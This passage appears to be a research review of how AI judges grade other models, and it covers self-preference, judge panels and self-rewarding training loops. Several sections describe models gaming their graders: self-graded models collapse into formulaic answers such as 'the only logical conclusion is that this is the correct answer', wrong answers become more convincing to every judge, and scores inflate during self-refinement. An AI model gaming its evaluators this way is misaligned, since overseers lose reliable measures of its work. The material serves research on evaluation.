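Differences in the author models' ability could also inflate the cross-family gains. Even a perfect judge can add only 10 points to the accuracy of an author that is right 90% of the time, but it can add 50 points for one that is right half the time. A strong model will judge more of these weaker authors when it evaluates other families. The gains therefore support using a model from another family as a checker, especially on maths and logic, where checking helped most, but they don't isolate the effect of sharing a family.

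### Replacing the judge in ProactBench

*ProactBench*, by Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026), shows how changing the judge can affect a ranking. The benchmark tests whether a chatbot acts on needs that a user has implied but not stated. GPT-5.4 wrote the marking criteria and judged the answers, and GPT-5.5, its successor, came first. To check for favouritism, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 judge seven models again on 50 of the 198 conversations. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the seven. None of the other three came first under any judge.

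| Model | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Kimi K2.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 |

Qwen3.5-397B, which had no judge from its family, came first under both replacements. Its lead is within the margin of error, which is about six or seven points either way for each score, so the sample doesn't show which model is best.

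The scores also show a clearer sign of bias. GPT-5.5, Claude and Kimi each got their highest mark from the judge that was the same model or a related one. That mark beat the average of the other two judges' marks by about 7 points for GPT-5.5 and Kimi and 5 for Claude. General leniency can't explain this, because the three judges' average marks across all seven models were within about a point of one another.

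GPT-5.5 kept its lead on one part of the test, which measures whether a model offers something useful after the user has declared the task finished. But the lead shrank from 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as judge to 8.2 with Claude and 5.0 with Kimi. GPT-5.4 may have influenced even these smaller margins, since all three judges applied the criteria it had written.

Other tests have found less favouritism. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and had them grade the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories by their own character or model family only slightly. Judges were also no better at recognising an author's character when they shared its model family. Two judges can therefore disagree considerably about quality without favouring models from their own family.

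### Leaving relatives out, panels and consensus

Excluding judges from the author's family is easy and addresses the best-documented form of the bias. It can't address preference leakage unless developers disclose which models' output they trained on, and most don't. It also doesn't help when models from separate developers make the same mistakes.

If a panel has one judge from each competing family, the judges' preferences for their own families roughly cancel. A model from a family with no judge on the panel would still be at a disadvantage. If each judge adds 5 points to a model from its own family, as the estimate by Awuni and colleagues implies, the unrepresented model loses about 1.25 points per comparison on a panel of four. As a rough guide to scale, the median gap between adjacent models in a snapshot of AlpacaEval's top ten was 1.09 points, though the two quantities are not identical.

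Panels also depend on their members making different mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found that a five-family panel reduced self-preference on code without removing it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on the lost independence. With $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent votes is about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

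The nine judges had an average correlation ($\rho$) of 0.391, so they were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, 5.1% of the test, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was unanimous on those items, so no weighting of the votes could have recovered the right answer. The test was fixed, and no generator was learning to exploit the panel.

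Another remedy gives some judges more influence than others. *EigenBench* (2025) ranks models by how well they follow a written set of values. The models grade one another, and those with higher grades have more influence on everyone's grades. The method assumes that models that follow the values better are also better at judging whether others follow them. That is a reasonable starting point where no answer key exists, but related models that share a misreading of the values can gain influence by giving one another high grades.

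The same thing can happen when judges are weighted by how often they agree with the majority. In a hypothetical panel of five judges marking 100 answers, three related judges make the same mistake on 10 answers and no other errors. The two unrelated judges mark those 10 correctly, but each makes 5 separate errors on the other 90. The related judges always form the majority, so they agree with it 100% of the time, while each unrelated judge agrees 85% of the time. The related judges therefore get more weight, even though they are right on 90% of answers and the unrelated judges on 95%.

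Weighting by consensus would thus give the least accurate judges the most influence. Consensus weighting works when the judges err independently and are usually right, because a judge that often disagrees with the rest is then probably mistaken. When relatives hold most of the votes, it lowers the outsiders' weights for being right where the relatives share an error. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on a sample of answers checked by people or programs would favour the two outsiders in this example, provided the sample included some of the mistakes the relatives share.

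## Training a model on its own grades

A judge that grades a fixed set of answers makes a fixed number of mistakes. In training, the answers change in response to the grades, so any kind of wrong answer the judge accepts becomes more common.

If a model compares only its own answers, a uniform bonus for its own text does not change their ranking, because it raises every score equally. Training can therefore amplify only the judge's preferences among those answers, such as a preference for longer or more confident ones.

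### The first self-grading loops

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B as both author and judge. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. Each round of training then had four steps:

- A separate, fixed chat model wrote new prompts.
- The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
- The same model scored each answer out of five, three times over, and the researchers averaged the scores.
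- The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair for DPO, unless their scores were equal.

The updated model did the writing and grading in the next round. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. It also seemed to have become a better judge, since its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%.

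Both results are weaker than they look. The win rate was based on GPT-4's judgments, and the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, which may have helped the later models win. The researchers also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but they were judging their own work. The human rankings covered answers written by people, so they can't show whether the model had become better at grading its own answers. Yuan and colleagues left open whether a model could learn to exploit its own grading.

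*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added training for the judge. Llama 3 8B wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each one 11 times. Then, as a "meta-judge", it compared two of its gradings of the same answer and picked the one it judged more accurate. These choices became training pairs for grading. To keep answers from getting longer, the researchers chose the shortest answer among those with scores near the top. After four rounds, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without the meta-judge reached 35.5%.

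The judge also began giving higher scores. When two gradings gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. After two rounds of training, the judge's average score for answers from the original model had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, so better answers can't explain the increase.

A higher average score doesn't directly distort DPO, which uses only the order of two answers. Training suffers when scores cluster near the maximum and the judge can no longer tell a good answer from a better one. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists this among the method's limitations.

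Other self-grading runs stopped improving early. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a version of Llama 3 8B that judged its own answers had length-corrected win rates of 20.3%, 21.8% and 16.9% over three rounds. The researchers used the same prompts in every round, which may have contributed to the final drop.

### Score inflation within a conversation

Grades can also diverge from quality without any change to the model's weights. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used one model as both judge and author to revise 23 college application essays. The judge scored an essay against a rubric and suggested improvements, the author rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. Three trained annotators graded each version with the same rubric, without seeing the conversation.

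With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. People agreed only that grammar and punctuation kept improving. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but human scores rose in the later rounds and the gap narrowed.

A preference for its own writing can't explain the result for GPT-3.5. When Pan and colleagues showed another copy of GPT-3.5 one essay at a time, without the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human scores. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. It was larger when both saw three earlier drafts than when both saw one.

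Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. The judge might also give higher scores because the conversation shows that the author followed its advice, although this would not explain why unequal histories reduced the gap. In either case, a new conversation removes much of the inflation, as it did for the coding agents in Khullar and colleagues' experiments. Pan and colleagues used only 23 starting essays, so the comparison between histories is less certain than the overall rise in scores.

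### When accuracy rises and then collapses

Self-grading works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution takes search to find but only a little arithmetic to check. Qwen2.5 7B generated the answers, and a frozen copy of the same model judged them correct or incorrect.

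Whether the generator learned to exploit the judge depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts, and the generator learned to exploit all but the most explicit one. With that prompt, performance improved by about 20%, as much as when a program checked the answers. The same model also trained on problems it had written, grading its own answers. It reached 43% on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition, before progress stopped. This was one point above GPT-4o.

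Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, kept training after accuracy had stopped improving. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. After each solution, the current version of the model answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was

$$r=\log p(\text{Yes}\mid \text{problem, solution, question})$$

For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Over six trials, the accuracy of both copies rose from about 30% to more than 90% at nearly the same rate. At this stage, training on the model's own grades therefore worked about as well as training on the answer key.

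With much longer training, the self-graded model's accuracy fell sharply while its reward kept rising. Its solutions became formulaic and had little connection to the problem. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Either the judge had become easy to fool or the generator had learned how to fool it. The run doesn't show which, because the same weights did both jobs. Frozen judges could also fail. With SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 as the judge, accuracy peaked and then declined even in a shorter run.

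Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges: the model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

Showing the judge some correct answers worked much better. When the judge's prompt included the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

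The form of the reward may explain why so few answers were enough. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 0.1 to the reward, while lowering it from 0.90 to 0.01 subtracts 4.5. If the author can't tell which problems the judge has the answer to, a trick that works on the rest can still lose a lot of reward on those. The experiment covers one small model on one set of problems, so 1% is not a general threshold.

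### One model in three roles

Some systems also have the model write the questions. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the proposer, solver and judge, and training in all three roles updated the same weights. The proposer earned more reward for clear questions and for questions on which the solver scored poorly. The solver earned more when the judge scored its answer highly.

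The training rewards the judge only for putting a single score in the required format, not for scoring accurately. Accuracy depends on a strict rubric, under which any factual or logical error should limit an answer to 3 out of 10, and on a filter that discards questions the judge scores below 0.7 out of 1.

In the best of four variants in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, the average score on the test benchmarks rose from 55.33 to 59.87. Without the question filter, the average was 56.15, so the filter seems to account for much of the gain. Turning off the judge's training lowered the average by 2.63 points, which is surprising because that training only teaches a format. Some of these differences may be variation between runs. The benchmarks had answer keys, so the gain isn't just inflated grading, but the paper does not report how often the judge accepted wrong answers during training.

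Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, used a separate judge and trained it without relying on its own scores. One Qwen3 model supplied the starting point for both a "challenger", which writes tasks, and a solver. The judge was an existing reward model with eight billion parameters. It learned from two kinds of pairs whose order came from how the answers had been produced:

- The solver's answer ranked above the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver had trained to answer well.
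- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks ranked above the solver's answer in a single attempt.

To check these assumptions, Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better. It agreed with the solver-over-challenger ranking 88% of the time at first and about 66% later. For the subtask pairs, it agreed 21% of the time in the first round, so most of those labels were probably wrong. Agreement passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%.

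With this judge, the 4B model improved for ten rounds, while two earlier methods peaked after the second. With a frozen judge, the model did about as well for three rounds but finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with an answer key and 4.4 points lower on open-ended tasks. The judge had already learned from a large collection of preferences before the loop began, although *J-Zero* describes its method as starting from "zero data". The results therefore don't show that a model can supply all its own standards.

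Checks on the questions can matter as much as checks on the answers. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote short programs and then predicted their output. No judge graded the predictions. In some runs, the reward was how many of the model's 16 attempts agreed. When a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from about 14% to 67%. Without the filter, the attempts converged on the same wrong answers within about 200 steps, and accuracy fell below 1%. The filter didn't give the model any correct answers, but it had to run the programs, which a judge that only reads the question can't do.

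### A hidden answer key

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how far a judge's verdicts move from the truth during self-play training, in which copies of one model write, judge and learn from the same answers. The main run used Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. It then scored every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the solution, and answers scoring 0.5 or more counted as accepted. For DPO, Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question.

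The audit used 1,319 other questions with known answers. These answers never appeared in a prompt and had no effect on training. Zhou deliberately kept the author model's accuracy low by switching off its extended reasoning and requiring a fixed reply format.

Over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to an average of 93.8%. Accuracy was 20.9% before training and 20.2% after.

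The judge-truth gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let $a$ be the author's accuracy, $f$ the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers the judge accepts) and $n$ the false-negative rate (the share of right answers it rejects). The judge accepts a share $a(1-n)$ of all answers correctly and $(1-a)f$ wrongly, so

$$\text{gap}=a(1-n)+(1-a)f-a=(1-a)f-an$$

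This has the same form as the bias formula by Roytburg and colleagues, with acceptance in place of preference. Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $f$ was 0.651 and $n$ was 0.036:

$$0.791\times0.651-0.209\times0.036\approx0.515-0.008=0.507$$

Adding the accuracy of 0.209 gives an acceptance rate of 0.716, which matches the measured value.

The calculation also shows that more than two-thirds of the final gap of 0.735 existed before training, when the judge was already accepting most wrong answers. Training added about 0.23, nearly all of it from the false-positive rate, which rose from 65.1% to 90.6% in one of the runs.

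To find out whether the answers or the judge had changed, Zhou froze the judge at its starting weights and tested it on a subset of 128 questions. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterwards, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. Zhou also ran a control that still used DPO but based the reward on an exact match with the correct answer instead of the judge's verdict. The gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by about three points, so DPO by itself was not responsible.

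Zhou argues that the errors involve content rather than surface tricks, because the wrong answers the judge accepted became shorter and had a clean structure. This rules out padding, but a judge may accept a solution because it is short and neat.

Accuracy stayed flat in Zhou's experiment, whereas Rentschler and Roberts found early gains with a related model on the same problems. Their model could write out full solutions, so it could raise its grade by solving more problems. Zhou's model had little room to do that, since even training on the true answers raised accuracy by only three points. Together, the experiments suggest that self-grading helps while the model can easily raise its grade by solving more problems, and that further training after that point mostly makes wrong answers more convincing.

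### Other judges accept the same mistakes

If the model had learned only its own judge's quirks, a judge from another family should have caught the errors. Zhou tested this by giving the same answers to other judges. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in the run with the smallest inflation.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
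| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although only Qwen3-4B had been used in it. Llama changed least in this run. Over all three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training. Llama must have accepted at least that many on average, because the panel accepted an answer only when every judge did.

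The panel had also become almost useless for identifying correct answers. In the run shown above, it accepted about 64% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones.

Using the panel's verdict as the training reward made the problem worse. On the 128-question subset, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. True accuracy did not change. Training a Qwen model with only Llama as its judge also left a gap of 0.40.

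### Why agreement offers little protection

Judges will make the same mistakes if they all respond to how plausible a solution looks. Suppose half of an author's wrong answers are convincing and half are clumsy, and that each of three judges accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the clumsy ones. Each judge alone accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept only 12.5%. But all three accept 72.9% of the convincing answers and 0.1% of the clumsy ones, or 36.5% of wrong answers overall.

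If training makes every wrong answer convincing, the panel's rate doubles to 72.9%, even though the judges have not changed. A majority vote would do even worse, rising from 50% to 97.2%.

Zhou proves a general version of this. Let $s$ be how plausible a wrong answer looks and $q_i(s)$ the probability that judge $i$ accepts it. If every $q_i$ rises with $s$, and the judges' remaining errors are independent, then

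$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\prod_i q_i(s)\Bigr]\geq\prod_i\mathbb{E}\bigl[q_i(s)\bigr]$$

The left side is the rate at which the whole panel accepts wrong answers, and the right side is the rate that unrelated judges would give. The same problem affects any voting rule under which an extra vote to accept can never turn acceptance into rejection. Making wrong answers more plausible can't reduce the false-positive rate of a panel that uses such a rule. The proof assumes that the judges share a sense of plausibility, so evidence that they do has to come from the data.

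Shared errors explain only part of the panel's failure after training. Based on how often each judge accepted wrong answers, three judges with independent errors would have jointly accepted 24% of them before training, but the actual figure was 44%. After training, the expected figure was 47% and the actual figure was 55%. By then, the main problem was that each judge accepted too many wrong answers on its own.

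### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to check more carefully did not stop it from accepting wrong answers. The ordinary prompt already told it to solve the problem independently, but the reply had to give the score before the explanation and could be at most 256 tokens long, so the judge probably chose a score before working anything out. Zhou then told the judge to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on the 128-question subset.

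The remedy that worked was to make the judge write down its own final answer first, then accept the author's answer only if the two matched. This cut the false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the author's solution throughout. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the same rule gave a rate of 3.5%.

A judge that has committed to an independent answer can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake. If the judge solves 93% of the problems, it gives a wrong answer to 7%, so

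$$f\leq 1-\text{judge's accuracy}=0.07$$

The actual rate is lower because two wrong answers seldom match. The judge's accuracy here must be measured on the problems the author got wrong, which may be harder than average. The limit also holds only if the judge ignores the author's solution when it writes its own.

To guarantee that, Zhou also hid the solution completely until the judge had answered. This version accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones on the full test set. When it supplied the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The reward prevented inflation, but the author's accuracy at maths stayed about the same.

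The result depends on a judge that can solve the problems. In this experiment, Qwen3-4B answered about 93% of them correctly as a judge but only about 20% as an author, because the author could not use its usual reasoning. The judge was in effect producing a fairly accurate answer key. A judge restricted in the same way as the author would often fail on the same questions and would do much less to limit false positives.

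Zhou tested a weaker judge on programming. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and Zhou selected those that a judge rated highest. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, its acceptance rate for the selected programs was 59 percentage points above their real success rate. Requiring it to commit to its own solution first widened this gap to 64 points. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the same requirement narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23.

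Commit-first judging also needs tasks where good answers should match, such as maths problems with a single numerical answer. It doesn't suit essays, because two good ones will have little wording in common. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but did not try this for open-ended work. A rubric written in advance would stop the judge from adapting its standard to the answer, but the judge would still have to decide whether the answer meets the rubric.

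### How much depends on accuracy

The gap is largest when the author is usually wrong. It can never exceed one minus the author's accuracy, since a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers. At any given moment this bound is true by arithmetic, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments show how close the gap comes to the bound.

| Author and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
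|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-14B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 42.2% | 0.578 | 0.531 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about common misconceptions | 89.3% | 0.107 | −0.041 |

When allowed to reason, the 4B model made few mistakes, but the judge still accepted 54% of them after training. The gap between judged and actual accuracy can therefore be small even when the judge is bad at catching mistakes.

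Suppressing reasoning is an artificial way to lower accuracy, so the 0.735 gap doesn't describe how models normally perform on school maths. But accuracy can also be low when a model reasons. Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length about recent programming problems, and about 30% of its programs worked. Before any training, it overestimated their success rate by 27.5 points. The models that wrote the answers in these tests had at most 14 billion parameters. A leading model would solve nearly all the maths problems, leaving little room for a gap, so the results matter most for tasks that such a model still often fails.

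Low accuracy does not always lead to inflation. Zhou repeated the loop five times with Gemma 3 12B as both author and judge, changing only the random seed. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise significantly in the other two, while accuracy stayed near 24% in all five. Answers also grew longer in the three inflated runs, where the share cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. Qwen's accepted errors grew shorter, so there may be no single style that persuades judges.

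Hiding the author's solution from the judge prevented inflation in all three Gemma runs that used it. The judge in those runs was Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on and a 2,048-token limit, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning.

### Is this self-preference?

Most of Qwen's acceptance of its own wrong answers is not self-preference, because Gemma, which did not write them, accepted more of them both before and after training. The result is consistent with collusion in which a generator learns to exploit its evaluator's weaknesses, many of which other evaluators share.

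A smaller self-preference could still be present. Before training, both judges accepted more of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers than of Gemma's. Qwen accepted 65% of its own and 35% of Gemma's, while Gemma accepted 76% of Qwen's and 54% of its own. Qwen's higher acceptance of its own wrong answers is therefore not enough to show strong favouritism.

The double difference from *K-Bench* separates the two effects. Qwen accepted its own mistakes about 31 points more often than Gemma's, and Gemma accepted Qwen's mistakes about 22 points more often than its own. The difference, about 8 points, is the two judges' self-preference added together, or about 4 points each if they were equally biased. The estimate is rough because the Qwen and Gemma answers covered different numbers of questions, and the Gemma sample had only about 190 wrong answers. Training raised Qwen's acceptance of its own wrong answers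 by about 25 points, far more than its estimated self-preference.

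## Training pools in which models take turns as author and judge

Zhou trained a model against a panel of three fixed judges, and its wrong answers became convincing enough to pass all three. Other methods train a whole pool of models, each of which writes answers, judges other models' answers and learns from the grades. Researchers hope that models with different strengths will correct one another's mistakes and that no author will be able to adapt to a single judge's weaknesses.

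### How a duel works in Sparta Alignment

Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Sparta Alignment*, trained a pool of ten models through duels. All ten began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the researchers fine-tuned each on a different collection of instructions and answers, such as code, scientific literature or ordinary chat. Training then ran for eight rounds of 1,000 prompts. Each prompt led to one duel:

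- The algorithm picks a model at random, then an opponent. With probability 0.6 the opponent is also random. Otherwise it is one of the five models closest to the first in reputation, a running score that starts out equal for all.
- Both models answer the prompt.
- The other eight models score both answers out of ten, with no correct solution to consult.
- The algorithm averages the scores, giving more weight to judges with a higher reputation. The two answers become a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen answer.
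- The winner's reputation rises and the loser's falls.

At the end of each round, all ten models train with DPO on all the pairs, including those from duels they only judged. No model scores its own answer, but every judge in this pool shares a base model with both authors.

If judge $k$ has reputation $R_k$ and gives answer A a score of $s_A^{(k)}$, the combined score is

$$\bar{s}_A=\frac{\sum_k R_k\,s_A^{(k)}}{\sum_k R_k}$$

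Suppose three judges score two answers as follows.

| Judge's reputation | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 8 | 6 |
| 100 | 7 | 7 |
| 80 | 5 | 9 |

Answer A gets (960 + 700 + 400) / 300 = 6.87 and answer B gets (720 + 700 + 720) / 300 = 7.13, so B wins. If the first judge is related to A's author and adds one point to its score for A out of favouritism, A's weighted average rises to 7.27 and A wins. With equal weights, B would still have won by 7.33 to 7.00. Reputation weighting makes the verdict easier to reverse here because it gives the most influence to a judge that already preferred A, which cuts B's lead from 0.67 to 0.27 before any favouritism.

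Because the verdict was reversed, training now makes answers like A more probable in all ten models, including the judge that gave B nine points.

### How a model gains reputation

After a duel between models $i$ and $j$, the reputation of model $i$ changes to

$$R_i+\kappa\,(\bar{s}_i-\bar{s}_j)\,\tanh(\sigma_i)\,\max\bigl(|\Phi(z_i)-\Phi(z_j)|,\,\epsilon\bigr),\qquad z_i=\frac{R_i-R_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}$$

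The constant $\kappa$, which was 1 in the experiments, scales the changes. The next factor is the difference between the two combined scores. The third factor depends on $\sigma_i$, which measures how much the model's reputation has fluctuated recently, so less stable reputations change faster. In the last factor, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference in reputation into an estimated chance of winning. The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the change above zero when two reputations are equal.

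Suppose A's author has a reputation of 110, B's author has 90, and $\sigma$ is 10 for both. Their estimated chances of winning are 0.92 and 0.08, so the last factor is 0.84, and $\tanh(10)$ is almost 1. If B wins by 0.27 points, its author gains about 0.22 and A's author loses the same amount.

Jiang and colleagues intended the last factor to give a larger gain for beating a stronger opponent, as in the Elo ratings used in chess. But in the published formula, the factor depends on the size of the reputation gap and not on which model was ahead, because $z_j=-z_i$. If the favourite had won by 0.27 points instead, it would also have gained 0.22. A leading model can therefore keep adding to its reputation by beating weak opponents.

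A further rule reduces the influence of low-ranked judges. In the second round, it multiplies the weight of the judge with the lowest reputation by zero. In the third, it multiplies the weight of the second-lowest by 0.1, and so on up to 0.6 in the eighth. These cuts are permanent, so a model that ranks last after one round cannot affect any later verdict, even if it becomes the best in the pool.

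Both rules give a judge more weight when its own answers win, and neither measures how well it grades. This makes some sense, because in tests by Chen, Wei and colleagues, the models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges overall. But those models were often worse at rejecting their own mistakes, so a model that writes good answers may still be a biased judge.

As with *EigenBench*, related models can gain influence by favouring one another, because a judge that helps a related model win also increases that model's weight in later verdicts.

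### Results from the first pool

Jiang and colleagues tested Sparta on 12 datasets against the best of the ten starting models, two self-rewarding methods in which one model grades itself, and two other forms of self-play. Sparta had the highest score on ten datasets, including one tie. Five of those were statistically significant improvements over the best alternative. On GSM8K, for example, Sparta's accuracy was 81.3%, compared with 78.5% for the best other method and 77.8% for the best starting model.

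Sparta's largest gains were on the two datasets without a simple answer key, where Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the answers. It beat the best alternative by 28% on Alpaca (general instructions) and by 11% on COM² (commonsense questions). Its average advantage on the other ten datasets was about 1.4%.

Gemini's grades for Sparta may be too high. One of the ten models had been trained on answers written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that model's answers then entered the preference pairs used to train the whole pool. This could cause preference leakage, although Li, Sun and colleagues found leakage to be much weaker through DPO than through direct imitation.

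The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | Alpaca (out of 10) | COM² (out of 10) | MedQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best starting model | 5.36 | 5.27 | 59.9% | 77.8% |
| Full method | 7.12 | 6.35 | 66.2% | 81.3% |
| Reputations never change | 6.17 | 5.49 | 64.7% | 76.5% |
| No permanent cuts to judges' weights | 6.63 | 6.10 | 65.1% | 78.1% |
| No random opponents | 6.04 | 5.73 | 65.4% | 77.9% |
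| No matching by reputation | 6.74 | 5.96 | 65.9% | 80.4% |

When reputations were held fixed, the pool did worse on all four datasets and fell below the best starting model on GSM8K. This supports having a reputation system, but not necessarily weighted judging, because reputation also determines which models are paired and which judges lose influence. Fixing it therefore disrupts all three parts of the method.

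Reputation was a poor guide to a model's ability. Its average correlation with performance was only 0.21. The strongest correlation was 0.52, on a dataset called Knowledge Crosswords, and even that is not statistically significant with only ten models. The models may have been too similar in ability for a strong correlation to appear. The researchers compared reputation only with how well models answered questions, not with how accurately they judged.

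They did not use reputation to choose the final model either. For each dataset, they saved all ten models after each of the eight rounds and picked whichever of these 80 versions did best on validation questions with known answers or reference solutions. The test questions were separate, so this doesn't invalidate the scores. But the method is unsupervised only during training, so someone without labelled data would have to choose a model another way.

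### Why a varied pool does better

In another experiment, a pool of ten different models beat a pool of ten copies of the best model by an average of 18.5% across Alpaca, COM² and MedQA. Favouritism is unlikely to explain this, because both authors in every duel between copies are the same model at first, so a general preference for that model's writing can't favour either side.

A simpler explanation is that copies of the same model write similar answers, so a model learns little from comparing them. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between chosen and rejected answers was 0.71 in Sparta and 0.93 when a single model graded its own answers. Different judges may also catch different errors, but the experiment changed the authors and judges together, so it can't separate the two effects.

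Increasing the pool from three models to ten also raised scores by 19.1% on Alpaca, 33.1% on COM² and 6.1% on MedQA. Some of the gain may come from averaging more verdicts rather than from having more authors, because a pool of ten leaves eight judges for each duel and a pool of three leaves only one.

The models' answers become less varied during training because all the models learn from the same pairs. By the last round, the average difference in meaning between the ten models' answers had fallen from 0.178 to 0.142, close to the 0.134 for repeated answers from one self-graded model. Jiang and colleagues warn that this may limit further improvement. If the models' judgments converge in the same way, the pool will also become less able to catch its own mistakes, but the researchers did not measure this.

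The judges shared some preferences from the start. When two answers reached the same conclusion, they consistently rejected the shorter one. In one published example, two models answered a medical question about which condition a healthy five-day-old boy, fed only on breast milk, is most at risk of without supplements. Both chose iron-deficiency anaemia, and the judges preferred the longer explanation, which the paper describes as more accurate. Standard paediatric advice points to rickets, because breast milk contains little vitamin D while a full-term baby's iron stores last for months. Training on this pair makes a longer defence of a wrong answer more probable in every model, and reweighting the judges could not prevent this because they all made the same mistake.

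### Pools with models from several developers

*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) kept Sparta's duels and slightly modified its reputation rule, but used three mixed pools of models. The first had nine models, including five variants of Qwen2.5-7B and one Llama. The second had eight models from academic projects, several of them also based on Qwen. The third had four general models from different developers: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and Phi-4.

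As in Sparta, only models outside a duel judge it. In the third pool, this leaves two judges, neither from the same developer as either author. In the first pool, most of the judges can be related to one author. When a Qwen2.5 variant duels the Llama model, four of the seven judges are also Qwen2.5 variants. If each gave the Qwen2.5 author an extra half point and all reputations were equal, that author's score would rise by 0.29, slightly more than B's lead in the worked duel.

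The method's main innovation is in how it selects questions. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the others respond. Here the "leader" is an algorithm that decides which questions the models will compete on, and the models are the followers. The probability of drawing question $k$ from a set of $K$ is

$$p_k=(1-\gamma)\frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}+\frac{\gamma}{K}$$

A question's weight $w_k$ grows when duels on it have been useful. With $\gamma=0.2$, a fifth of the draws are spread evenly across all questions, so no question disappears. A duel is useful if the answers score above a minimum but below full marks and the gap between their scores is close to a target. The target gap starts large and shrinks, so the models learn from clear differences first and finer ones later.

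All these quantities come from the judges' scores. A shared bias can therefore influence which questions the pool practises as well as who wins.

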